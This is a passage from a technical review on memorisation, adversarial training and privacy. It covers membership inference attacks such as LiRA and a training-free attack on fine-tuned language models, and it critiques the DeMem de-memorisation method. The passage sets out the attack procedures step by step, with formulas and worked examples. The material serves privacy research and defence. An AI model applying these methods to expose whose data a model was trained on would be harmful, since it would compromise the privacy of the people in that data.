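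Liang and Li also say that grokked classifiers remain more robust through unlearning. Accuracy on unaltered pictures can't establish this, but they report a related measure, the number of boundaries between the network's linear regions close to a picture. A classifier with fewer nearby boundaries responds more smoothly to small changes, which should make it harder to mislead. For retained pictures, unlearning raised the average count from 7.4 to 15.2 in the grokked ResNet and from 28.0 to 35.4 in the ResNet from before grokking. Unlearning therefore roughly doubled the grokked classifier's count, but it was still smoother than the other was before unlearning.

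It is doubtful whether this helps with language models. Liang and Li could not get Phi-1.5, a small language model, to grok the full set of fictitious authors in TOFU, so they compared examples it learned thoroughly within 20 passes through the data with those that took longer. A measure of how easily the text could be extracted started at 0.597, and gradient ascent on 50 examples lowered it to 0.344 for the early examples and 0.518 for the late ones. But a model may learn an example early because it resembles many others, while late examples may be the unusual ones that it has to memorise. If so, the memorised texts, which most need removal, are also the hardest to remove.

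## How adversarial training changes memorisation

Removing memorised text can make a language model easier to mislead, and training a model to resist altered inputs can make it memorise more. Nearly all the evidence for this second effect comes from image classifiers. It mostly concerns privacy, because researchers usually measure the extra memorisation with membership inference.

### Why robustness can require more memorisation

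Adversarial training pushes a classifier to give the same label to every picture in a neighbourhood around each training picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, and under the usual limit each can change by up to 8 brightness levels. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) compare this to adding "virtual training points" around each picture.

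Much of an adversarially trained classifier's resistance to alterations applies only to its training pictures. One of Song and colleagues' classifiers, trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, labelled 96% of altered training pictures correctly but only 47% of altered new ones. Because of this gap, the classifier's behaviour can reveal more about individual training pictures than it would if the classifier had learned a general rule that worked equally well on new ones.

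Adversarially trained classifiers also label fewer pictures correctly using general patterns alone. The same classifier labelled 87% of unaltered new pictures correctly, compared with 95% for an ordinary classifier. Both labelled almost every training picture correctly, so the adversarially trained one must have fitted more of them individually. An ordinary classifier could label a typical photograph of a boat without training on it, but an adversarially trained one may need that photograph in its training set to label it correctly, which would give the photograph a higher memorisation score.

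Song and colleagues removed ten CIFAR-10 pictures at a time, retrained the classifier, and measured how its confidence on those pictures changed. Across 60 pictures, the change was larger with adversarial training. The test was small, and confidence varies somewhat between training runs even when the data stay the same. A more reliable comparison needs many models trained with each picture and many trained without it.

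### The likelihood ratio attack

The most successful membership inference attack makes this comparison. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* after finding that a simple loss threshold reveals very little. On a set of CIFAR-10 pictures, half of them from the training set, the threshold attack was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where the attack should be most reliable, only 48% were training pictures. The attack worked mainly by identifying high-loss pictures as not being in the training set.

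As with text, a low loss may only mean that a picture is easy. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) allows for this by working out what loss to expect for each picture:

1. Train many "shadow" models on random parts of a dataset, so that half of them have trained on the picture and half have not.
2. Take each shadow model's probability $p$ for the correct label and convert it to $\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which gives values close to a normal distribution.
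3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models that trained on the picture and another to the rest.
4. Calculate $\phi$ for the model under attack and compare how likely it is under each distribution:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

The attack classifies the picture as a training example if $\Lambda$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose that for an odd photograph of a boat, $\phi$ averages 4 in the models that trained on it and 0 in the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the model under attack gives the correct label a probability of 0.98, $\phi$ is 3.9 and $\Lambda$ is about 1,900, which is strong evidence that the model trained on the photograph. For an ordinary boat, the averages might be 4.2 and 4.0. The same probability of 0.98 would give a $\Lambda$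 of 0.96, which is almost no evidence either way.

The memorisation score compares only how often two groups of models predict the right label. LiRA uses the same two groups and also takes into account how confident their predictions are.

### Why average accuracy misleads

The true-positive rate of an attack is the share of training examples it identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of other examples it wrongly identifies as training examples. Suppose an attacker has the records of 10,000 people, of whom 100 took part in a medical study. Two attacks might perform like this:

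| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 50% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 0.1% |
| Participants identified | 50 | 20 |
| Other people wrongly identified | 990 | About 10 |
| Share of identifications that are right | 5% | 67% |
| Average of the accuracy on each group | 70% | 60% |

Attack A has the higher average accuracy, but someone who acted on its results would nearly always be wrong. Attack B finds fewer participants but is a much greater threat to those it finds. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less.

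By this standard, the loss threshold identified essentially none of the training pictures in CIFAR-10 or in CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. LiRA identified 8.4% of them in CIFAR-10 and 27.6% in CIFAR-100. The two attacks are much closer in average accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 59.4% for the threshold and 63.8% for LiRA. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best black-box attack at very low false-positive rates.

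### First evidence of a privacy cost

The first experiments on adversarial training came before LiRA and measured membership inference by average accuracy. Song and colleagues tested six defences, three that train on adversarial examples and three that train on a provable upper limit on the worst-case loss. They used two attacks, one that applies a threshold to the classifier's confidence and a new one that alters the picture before measuring confidence. The second was usually stronger, because a robust classifier resists alterations better on its training pictures.

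On CIFAR-10, the best attack was right 57.4% of the time against an ordinary classifier and 75.7% against the PGD-trained one. Since guessing gives 50%, the attacker's advantage over guessing grew about 3.5-fold. Attack accuracy also rose with the strength of the defence, from 66.5% when training used alterations of up to 2 brightness levels to 72.4% with up to 4 and 75.7% with up to 8.

The exception was Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, where the three provable defences reduced attack accuracy from 57.1% to between 50.6% and 52.7%. Poor fitting could explain the drop, since these classifiers mislabelled at least 10% of their training data. To test this, Song and colleagues applied one of the provable defences to a fifth of CIFAR-10, a set small enough for the classifier to fit. The defence then raised attack accuracy from 71.5% to as much as 78.5%. The loss of privacy thus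 seems to come from fitting the neighbourhoods successfully, so a defence that fails to fit them may not reduce privacy.

### When adversarial training reduces the risk

Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved that adversarial training can also make membership inference harder. The proof covers a simple linear classifier with two classes. Every feature has an average of $\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Hayes compared the average loss on new data with the average loss on training data, since a larger gap makes membership easier to infer. When the alteration limit $\epsilon$ is below $\mu$, adversarial training widens the gap if the number of training examples $n$ satisfies

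$$n > \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu\epsilon}\,\log\frac{\mu+\epsilon}{\mu-\epsilon}$$

If $\sigma$ equals $\mu$ and $\epsilon$ is half of $\mu$, the right-hand side is about 1.1, so adversarial training increases the risk for any training set with at least two examples. If $\epsilon$ is $2\mu$, adversarial training reduces the gap for training sets of any size. But an alteration that large can turn an average member of one class into an average member of the other. Hayes accepts that "adversarial example" is then the wrong term, because the correct label may have changed.

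The experiments on real pictures are more relevant. With the usual limit of 8 brightness levels and 200 to 500 CIFAR-10 training pictures, adversarially trained classifiers were harder to attack than ordinary ones, probably because an ordinary classifier trained on this few pictures already overfits so badly that adversarial training can add little more. As the training set grew, the risk fell for both, but it fell faster for the ordinary classifiers, which ended up safer.

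### Which pictures become exposed

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, questioned the early evidence because confidence attacks tend to miss the most memorised pictures. These pictures are often hard to classify, so a classifier may be less confident about one it trained on than about an easy picture it has never seen. They repeated the comparison with LiRA, training 128 classifiers with each method on random halves of the data.

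The study tested PGD adversarial training and three variants. TRADES trains on the ordinary loss and also penalises differences between the model's outputs for a picture and for its altered version. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) alters the weights as well as the pictures during training, so that small changes to the weights do less damage. TRADES-AWP combines the two. In the table, "exposed" means the share of training pictures that LiRA identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

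| Training method | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | CIFAR-10 exposed | CIFAR-100 robust accuracy | CIFAR-100 exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| PGD | 38.8% | 23.8% | 16.9% | 68.6% |
| TRADES | 45.2% | 17.9% | 19.7% | 60.2% |
| AWP | 45.9% | 10.6% | 23.9% | 39.9% |
| TRADES-AWP | 48.8% | 12.4% | 23.3% | 57.5% |

With the better attack, every form of adversarial training still exposed more pictures than ordinary training did, which confirms the main finding of 2019. However, the most robust methods didn't expose the most pictures. AWP was more robust than PGD on both datasets and exposed far fewer. On CIFAR-10, AWP's results varied so much between classifiers that the increase over ordinary training may be due to chance.

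AWP's advantage may come partly from fitting its training data less completely. On CIFAR-100, it labelled only 85.3% of its training pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for PGD. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, AWP exposed fewer pictures than PGD but was slightly less robust, at 43.7% compared with 45.2%.

Li, Li and colleagues estimated memorisation scores for 5,000 CIFAR-100 pictures. PGD generally raised the scores, and many pictures that an ordinary classifier hadn't memorised now had high ones. For example, the two LiRA distributions for a raccoon with a low score overlapped under ordinary training but moved apart under adversarial training. For a camel with a high score, they were already far apart and changed little. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, because memorisation scores can't exceed 1.

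A developer therefore can't find the pictures at risk by testing an ordinary classifier first. A defence that targets exposed examples, such as Luo and Li's DeMem, has to measure exposure under adversarial training.

LiRA takes a lot of compute to run, and *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* proposes a warning sign that takes less, the loss on new data divided by the loss on training data. This ratio closely tracked LiRA's success. The gap between training and test accuracy is a poorer guide. It had a correlation of only 0.22 with LiRA's success when Li, Li and colleagues compared classifiers trained with different forms of data augmentation on CIFAR-10. The two results are compatible because loss, unlike accuracy, reflects how confident a classifier is.

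### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can also make a model memorise in a way that harms its robustness. In robust overfitting, further training improves robust accuracy on the training pictures while robust accuracy on new pictures falls. Hayes describes work by Rice and colleagues, who found that the gap between training and test error was larger for altered pictures than for unaltered ones, and that stopping training early reduced the overfitting.

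To test how much of this fitting could be memorisation, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, gave the training pictures completely random labels. A classifier can fit such labels only by memorising them. Some adversarial training methods still fitted the altered pictures, while others failed to converge. Deep networks thus have enough capacity to memorise whole neighbourhoods of altered pictures, and Dong and colleagues conclude that this memorisation can cause robust overfitting.

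One explanation is that normal training labels assign all the probability to one class, even though an altered picture may be ambiguous. Suppose an unclear picture of a cat looks even more like a dog after the alteration. Training the model to be certain that it shows a cat pushes the decision boundary into the region where dogs belong. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes this as excessive memorisation of labels that damages the robust decision boundary.

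Atypical examples cause a related problem. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that PGD-trained classifiers fitted almost all the altered versions of atypical training pictures, but their accuracy on altered versions of new atypical pictures stayed near 10% throughout training. Memorisation did improve accuracy on unaltered atypical pictures, as the long-tail argument predicts.

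A likely reason is that an unusual new picture may be close enough to a memorised one to get the right label but still lie near the edge of the protected region, where a small alteration can push it out. A typical picture is usually surrounded by many others of its class, whose neighbourhoods together cover a larger region.

Fitting atypical pictures also made the classifiers worse on typical ones. An atypical member of one class may resemble another class, so training the classifier to give all nearby pictures the same label can make it mislabel ordinary members of that other class. Adversarial training weakens the case for memorising rare examples, because it increases the privacy risk and adds little robustness on those examples.

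### Can memorised errors make a model fragile?

Memorising wrong labels could in theory make even an ordinary classifier vulnerable to adversarial attack. Suppose a training picture shows a cat but has the label "dog", and the classifier memorises it. An attacker can then take any new cat picture within the alteration limit of the mislabelled one and change it into that picture, which makes it an adversarial example. The classifier could be vulnerable in this way even if it labelled every unaltered new picture correctly.

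How much this matters depends on how close the data points are to each other. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $\eta$ the share with wrong labels, and $q$ the chance that a training example lies within the alteration limit of a given new input. If the classifier memorises every wrong label, and the errors are independent of position, the share of new inputs at risk is at least

$$1 - (1 - \eta q)^n$$

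With 50,000 examples and 1% wrong labels, this is 39% if $q$ is one in 1,000, but only 0.5% if $q$ is one in 100,000. Two different photographs rarely match to within 8 brightness levels at every pixel, so for photographs $q$ is probably close to zero. The argument then works only if the classifier also gives the wrong label throughout a sizeable region around the mislabelled picture, which depends on the shape of its decision boundary.

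Researchers disagree about how much memorisation contributes overall to models' vulnerability to adversarial attack. Li, Luo and colleagues state in their 2025 survey that memorising atypical examples undermines robustness. *Memorization in deep learning* infers that memorisation is not the source of the vulnerability, though it notes a lack of direct tests. It relies on earlier work that attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns that help a classifier label ordinary pictures but can be reversed by a small alteration. A classifier could learn these patterns even from perfectly labelled data.

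One measurement by Song and colleagues supports the second view. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labelled none of the altered pictures correctly, whether or not they came from the training set. Memorised errors are very unlikely to explain such a complete failure, since most of the training labels are right. They may still make an otherwise robust classifier more fragile.

### The size needed for a smooth fit

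Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, approach the question through the size of the model. A model is smooth if small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output. They proved that a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy examples, each described by $d$ numbers, must somewhere have a slope of at least roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

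ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. About $n$ parameters can be enough to fit the examples, but a smooth fit needs on the order of $nd$. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each, $nd$ is about 154 million. A network with 11 million parameters would be too small by a factor of 14, and the formula would give a slope of about 3.7.

The theorem assumes that part of each label is noise that the input doesn't predict, and that the model fits the training data more closely than this noise would allow without memorisation. It also assumes that the inputs come from a distribution that is spread out in many dimensions, such as a high-dimensional normal distribution, or from a mixture of a limited number of such distributions. Finally, the parameters must be bounded in size, and small changes to them must have a limited effect on the output.

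Even when the assumptions hold, a steep slope somewhere doesn't mean an attacker can mislead the model on most inputs. The theorem gives only the minimum size at which a smooth fit is possible, so a larger model isn't necessarily smooth. Extra size also weakens privacy in practice, since Song and colleagues found that larger adversarially trained classifiers fitted more of the altered training pictures and were easier to attack with membership inference.

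### Membership inference on language models

Whether any of this applies to language models depends first on how well membership inference works on them. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters to run LiRA at this scale. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random training passage above a random unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

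For models trained once on an amount of text typical for their size, the attack's highest AUC was 0.699, and its AUC on the largest model was 0.553. Repetition made the attack more successful. For a model with 44 million parameters, training twice on half the text instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

Some earlier studies attacked pre-trained models with much less compute and reported an AUC of about 0.8. But they compared training text with text written later, so an attack could succeed by detecting differences between older and newer text.

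Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between whether LiRA, a membership inference attack, succeeded on a passage and whether the passage could be extracted from the model. So even if adversarial training made membership inference easier on language models, they wouldn't necessarily recite more of their training text.

Fine-tuned models are much easier to attack, because developers often fine-tune on a small dataset and repeat it several times. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare a fine-tuned model with the original pre-trained one. They look only at tokens where the fine-tuned model's first choice is wrong, and calculate

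$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{total rise in the log-probability of the correct tokens}}{\text{total fall in the log-probability of the correct tokens}}$$

Suppose fine-tuning on Marta Ilves's notice raises the probability of each of her last four digits from 0.10 to 0.20, but another digit remains the first choice each time, so the greedy extraction test finds nothing. The log probability of each correct digit rises by 0.69, or about 2.8 in total. If the log probabilities of the correct tokens at the model's other errors fell by 0.4 in total, the score is 2.8/0.4 = 7, which suggests that the notice was in the fine-tuning data.

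The table shows the share of training passages that the attack identified at a false-positive rate of 1% for three models tested on XSum, a collection of news articles.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, removed most of the risk. The attacker needs the original model and the fine-tuned model's token probabilities, so the threat is greatest for models based on public weights.

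### What might carry over

None of these language models was adversarially trained, so the loss of privacy from adversarial training has been measured only in image classifiers. Li, Li and colleagues tested data augmentation on two non-image datasets, but they left out adversarial training because those data, like text, have no standard definition of an adversarial example.

The effect of adversarial training on a language model would probably depend on what the altered text trains the model to produce. If a developer trained a model on many rewordings of Marta's notice, such as "Ring Marta Ilves" and "Phone Marta Ilves", all followed by 0147, the rewordings would act much like extra copies of the notice. The model would probably memorise her number more strongly and produce it after more prefixes.

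When developers train a chatbot to withstand harmful prompts, the correct output is usually a refusal. Marta's number appears in neither the prompts nor the refusals, so this training does not reward the model for storing it. The training could still make membership inference easier for the prompts, especially if the developer reuses a small set of them many times.

The arguments about fragility are even harder to apply to language models. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem covers models whose average error over the whole training set is below the noise level. The next word in a text is partly unpredictable, which resembles this noise, but the capacity estimates described earlier suggest that a large language model can memorise only a tiny part of its training text. The Memory Dial experiments, which directly increased the pressure to memorise, gave inconclusive results on robustness.

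A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of a language model on the same private records, one normally and one with adversarial alterations, and then run membership inference and extraction on both. Fine-tuning keeps the compute manageable because it doesn't require training thousands of models from scratch.

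## Selective de-memorisation during adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes more of an image classifier's training pictures to membership inference. Differential privacy can protect them, but adding it may cost much of the accuracy and robustness the classifier would otherwise have. Luo and Li designed their version of DeMem to avoid that cost. Their argument has three premises:

1. Differential privacy restricts every training example in the same way, however high or low its risk of exposure.
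2. Most of the lost accuracy comes from low-risk examples, which the classifier needs in order to be robust.
3. An example's loss indicates how strongly the classifier has memorised it.

If all three hold, a penalty aimed at high-loss examples should protect privacy with few drawbacks. But the evidence for each is weaker than it looks, and the penalty appears to act on the wrong examples.

### One rule with unequal effects

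Private gradient descent applies the same clipping limit and noise to every example, but clipping shortens long gradients the most. With the limit of 10 used in Luo and Li's experiments, it cuts a gradient of length 40 to 10 and leaves one of length 5 unchanged. Atypical and mislabelled examples tend to have long gradients because the classifier gets them badly wrong. Clipping therefore already acts most strongly on the kind of example that DeMem is meant to target.

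The noise has unequal effects too. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analysed small image networks trained on classes with one common and one rare feature. They proved an upper limit on each group's loss, in which the part due to noise is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma_n}{\Lambda \, \gamma \, \|u\|}$$

Here $\sigma_n$ is the strength of the noise, $\gamma$ is the group's share of the training data and $\|u\|$ is the strength of its feature. The factor $\Lambda$ shrinks as clipping gets harsher. If one group is ten times rarer than another but otherwise identical, this term is ten times larger for the rarer group. The same holds within a class, so the harm is greater for an unusual boat than for an ordinary one.

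In their tests on synthetic data, the gaps between groups widened as the noise increased. They also trained a classifier privately on MNIST and found that the digits it got wrong were more often poorly written. This evidence is weaker because an ordinary classifier probably struggles with those digits too.

### Which examples lose accuracy

Xu and Chen's result conflicts with the premise that low-risk examples account for most of the accuracy loss. To support that premise, Luo and Li grouped CIFAR-100 pictures by memorisation score and compared two classifiers, one trained with private gradient descent. Private training lowered overall accuracy from 70.14% to 54.13%, and they attribute a significant part of the loss to pictures with low scores. In the next part of the paper, however, they write that the drop comes mainly from pictures with scores above zero, which carry more risk. The 2025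 survey by Li and colleagues, which Luo co-wrote, also says that private training makes models disproportionately forget memorised examples.

These statements may partly reflect different ways of counting. For example, if 80% of pictures are low-risk and accuracy falls by 10 points on them and by 30 points on the rest, the overall drop is 14 points. Low-risk pictures account for 8 of those points, even though accuracy falls three times as far on high-risk pictures.

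The comparison may also have favoured Luo and Li's conclusion. If a picture has a memorisation score of 0.9, classifiers that haven't trained on it label it correctly at most 10% of the time. If Luo and Li measured accuracy on pictures left out of training, as their term "test accuracy" suggests, noise could barely lower accuracy on such a picture. Low-score pictures would then account for most of the drop, whatever the noise did to the others.

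These two classifiers probably had no adversarial training either, since the 70.14% is far above the 50.87% that Luo and Li report for PGD training on the same dataset.

### Does differential privacy weaken robustness?

Luo and Li cite *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) as evidence that it does. Tursynbek and colleagues trained two classifiers on MNIST, one normally and one with differential privacy. On unaltered digits, the private classifier was 2.6 points less accurate (96.5% vs. 99.1%). When a PGD attack could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range, the gap grew to 19.6 points (60.9% vs. 80.4%).

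The private classifier also performed poorly on images altered in non-adversarial ways. Changing the brightness reduced its accuracy to 27.6%, while the ordinary classifier scored 96.7%. Adding more noise during training made the private classifier less robust, as did clipping gradients to a shorter length with the noise held constant.

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that poorly chosen settings can explain such results. The clipping limit and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, don't affect the formal privacy guarantee but have a large effect on robustness. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 2$, they report:

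| Learning rate | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy (up to 2 brightness levels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 84.4% | 75.5% |
| 1/64 | 89.5% | 81.0% |
| 1/8 | 92.5% | 72.8% |
| 1/2 | 92.7% | 27.0% |

The best private classifier had slightly higher robust accuracy than the best non-private one, which reached 79.6%. A developer who looked only at ordinary accuracy would choose the classifier in the last row and might wrongly conclude that privacy destroys robustness.

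Bu and Zhang use a linear classifier, with one class more varied than the other, to explain how clipping could help. In ordinary training, the more varied class produces larger gradients and pulls the decision boundary to where ordinary accuracy is highest, which is not where robust accuracy is highest. If clipping makes all gradients the same length, the boundary can settle in a more robust position.

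Most of their favourable results have a narrow basis. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers in the table, they trained only a final linear layer, on features a network had already learned from public ImageNet pictures. They also tested a private CIFAR-10 network without such features, and report that with suitable settings no non-private network beat it on both accuracy and robustness. But when they trained whole networks on photographs of faces, a ResNet's robust accuracy at the same limit was about 1% with or without privacy, though they hadn't searched carefully for the best settings. Public features can also fail when the private pictures look different from the public ones. In Xu and Chen's experiments, rotating the CIFAR-10 pictures used for private fine-tuning and testing by 67.5 degrees cut a ResNet's accuracy from 91% to 37%.

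Tests can also overstate robustness. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) reports that private training sometimes produces networks with misleading gradients, which cause attacks to fail even though damaging alterations exist. This may explain some earlier reports of improved robustness. All the attacks that Bu and Zhang list use gradients, so their results need confirmation from attacks that don't.

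### Adding privacy to adversarial training

Bu and Zhang also combined private and adversarial training, again on the public features. This table allows alterations of up to 4 brightness levels and uses the settings that gave the best robust accuracy in their search:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 53.6% |
| Private ($\epsilon = 2$) | 89.7% | 68.9% |
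| Adversarial | 93.4% | 83.1% |
| Private and adversarial ($\epsilon = 2$) | 90.5% | 75.6% |

Adding privacy to adversarial training lowered robust accuracy by 7.5 points. Luo and Li's own combination did much worse, with accuracy on unaltered images falling from 81.34% to 38.64% on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, they give the drop as 50.87% to 20.35% in the abstract but 50.87% to 31.27% in the results table.

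Their settings help explain the damage. They used a noise multiplier of 0.05, compared with 1.3 in Tursynbek and colleagues' main experiments. They clipped gradients to length 10, so one picture can change the sum of a batch's gradients by up to 10. The noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is 20 times smaller and gives little formal protection.

The noise can still overwhelm training because it affects every weight. ResNet-50, the network that Luo and Li used, has about 24 million weights, so the noise vector has a length of about $0.5 \times \sqrt{24{,}000{,}000}$, or 2,400. In a batch of 128 pictures, for example, the clipped gradients add up to a length of at most 1,280. A larger batch or fewer trainable weights would reduce the noise relative to the gradients. This baseline therefore doesn't show how well a well-tuned version of private training would perform.

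Luo and Li report no membership inference results for the adversarially trained private classifiers, so it is also unclear how much privacy was gained for the lost accuracy. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, criticise weak baselines of this kind. They tuned private gradient descent for high accuracy, giving up any meaningful privacy guarantee. At similar accuracy on CIFAR-10, it still protected the training images better than five defences that offer no formal guarantee. DeMem was not among the five, but it should be compared with private gradient descent tuned in the same way, at equal robust accuracy.

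*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that combining the two kinds of training also creates practical difficulties. Adversarial training may use several altered versions of a picture, which takes more time and memory. The privacy calculation has to treat those versions as data about one person. If the program clips the gradients of five versions separately and then adds them up, that person's picture can contribute five times the limit.

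### Loss as a sign of memorisation

Memorisation scores take too much computation to use during training, so DeMem uses the loss instead. On CIFAR-100, Luo and Li found a rank correlation between loss and memorisation score of 0.501 for training images and 0.784 for test images. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the images by loss gives the same order as ranking them by memorisation score.

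The higher figure follows almost by definition. Classifiers label almost every picture correctly after training on it, so a picture's memorisation score is roughly the chance that classifiers mislabel it when they haven't trained on it. The loss of a classifier that hasn't trained on the picture measures much the same thing.

During training, DeMem can use only the loss on training pictures, and this loss has a correlation of 0.501 with the memorisation scores. Memorising a picture lowers its loss, so a thoroughly memorised picture can look like an easy one. The scores also came from Feldman and Zhang's classifiers, which had ordinary training. A picture with a low score under ordinary training can become exposed under adversarial training, as the raccoon described earlier did.

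Other measures are computed over the course of training rather than from a single loss. Li and colleagues describe one that counts how often the classifier labels a picture correctly during a single training run. It had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the share of retrained classifiers that label the picture correctly, which takes much more compute to measure. Another is how much the picture's gradient varies during training.

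Unusual but correctly labelled pictures and mislabelled ones both tend to have a high loss, so loss alone does not separate them. Li and colleagues suggest that valid rare examples suffer a smaller drop in accuracy under adversarial attack than outliers do, and that different models agree more about them. A selective method could use those differences to suppress errors and keep useful rare examples.

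### What the variance penalty does

For a batch $B$ of $N$ examples, DeMem adds the variance of the losses to the ordinary objective:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\ell_i - \bar{\ell})^2$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss of example $i$, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average loss in the batch and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Luo and Li don't derive how this changes the training of individual examples, but it follows from the formula. If $L$ is the average loss, differentiating with respect to $\ell_i$ gives

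$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{total}}}{\partial \ell_i} = \frac{1}{N}\big[1 + 2\lambda(\ell_i - \bar{\ell})\big]$$

The expression in square brackets is the weight on the example's gradient, which is 1 in ordinary training. A weight of 2 makes training push the example's loss down twice as hard, and a negative weight makes training raise it. For a batch with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, the average is 0.6 and the weights are:

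| Loss | $\lambda = 0.2$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2.0 | 1.56 | 2.4 | 6.6 |

The penalty makes the classifier fit the high-loss example more closely and the others less closely. The classifier reduces the penalty by lowering the loss on that example, which for an atypical or mislabelled picture usually means memorising it. Luo and Li intend the opposite, writing that extra penalties on high-loss examples will reduce the memorisation of those examples.

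The penalty can't prevent complete memorisation either. If the classifier fits every training picture perfectly, all the losses are zero and so is their variance.

A competing method pushes the variance in the opposite direction. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk in Membership Inference by Convex-Concave Loss*, argue that similar losses across the training set make membership easier to infer. They cite an approximation, derived for models that predict numbers rather than classes, in which an attack's true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate by

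$$\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) - \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\sigma_S}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_D}\right)$$

The error function, erf, comes from the normal distribution. The spread of the losses is $\sigma_S$ for training data and $\sigma_D$ for new data. If the training losses are half as spread out as the new ones, the attacker's advantage is about 30 percentage points. If they are a quarter as spread out, it is about 49 points.

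Liu and colleagues therefore add a term that favours examples the classifier already predicts well. With equal weight on that term and the ordinary loss, a quadratic version of their method gives the four examples above gradient weights of 1.36, 1.36, 1.24 and 0.58. It reduced the advantage of a loss-based attack from 29.67 to 18.40 points without reducing test accuracy. This is a relative reduction of 38%, not the 62% they report, which is the share that remained.

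Their argument doesn't refute DeMem. The approximation describes a single threshold for all examples, whereas LiRA, the attack Luo and Li used, sets a separate standard for each picture. Making losses more similar across pictures therefore doesn't necessarily make any one picture easier to identify.

### What Luo and Li measured

Luo and Li trained 128 ResNet-50 classifiers with each adversarial training method. They trained each classifier on about 30,000 pictures, left out about 30,000, and used each picture to train half the classifiers. The table gives averages over ten of the 128. As before, "exposed" means the share that LiRA identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

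| Dataset and training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 81.3% | 36.0% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD + DeMem | 80.1% | 35.0% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 80.8% | 44.4% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES + DeMem | 80.8% | 42.9% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 50.9% | 15.8% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD + DeMem | 50.5% | 15.6% | 64.7% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 49.4% | 18.9% | 52.6% |
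| CIFAR-100, TRADES + DeMem | 49.3% | 16.8% | 47.8% |

With PGD on CIFAR-10, DeMem cut exposure by 39% and lowered robust accuracy by 0.9 points. The reduction in exposure is far larger than the variation between classifiers, which is about one point. On CIFAR-100, where many more pictures were exposed to begin with, DeMem cut exposure by only 4% with PGD and 9% with TRADES. The TRADES classifiers also lost 2.2 of their 18.9 points of robust accuracy, which is not a negligible loss.

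The adversarial training method mattered more than the DeMem penalty. On CIFAR-10, TRADES without DeMem exposed slightly fewer pictures than PGD with DeMem, and its robust accuracy was 9.3 points higher. On CIFAR-100, TRADES alone was also more robust and exposed far fewer pictures. A developer using PGD would gain more by switching to TRADES than by adding DeMem, and could then decide whether adding DeMem as well would reduce exposure enough to justify the lost robustness.

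### Why exposure might fall anyway

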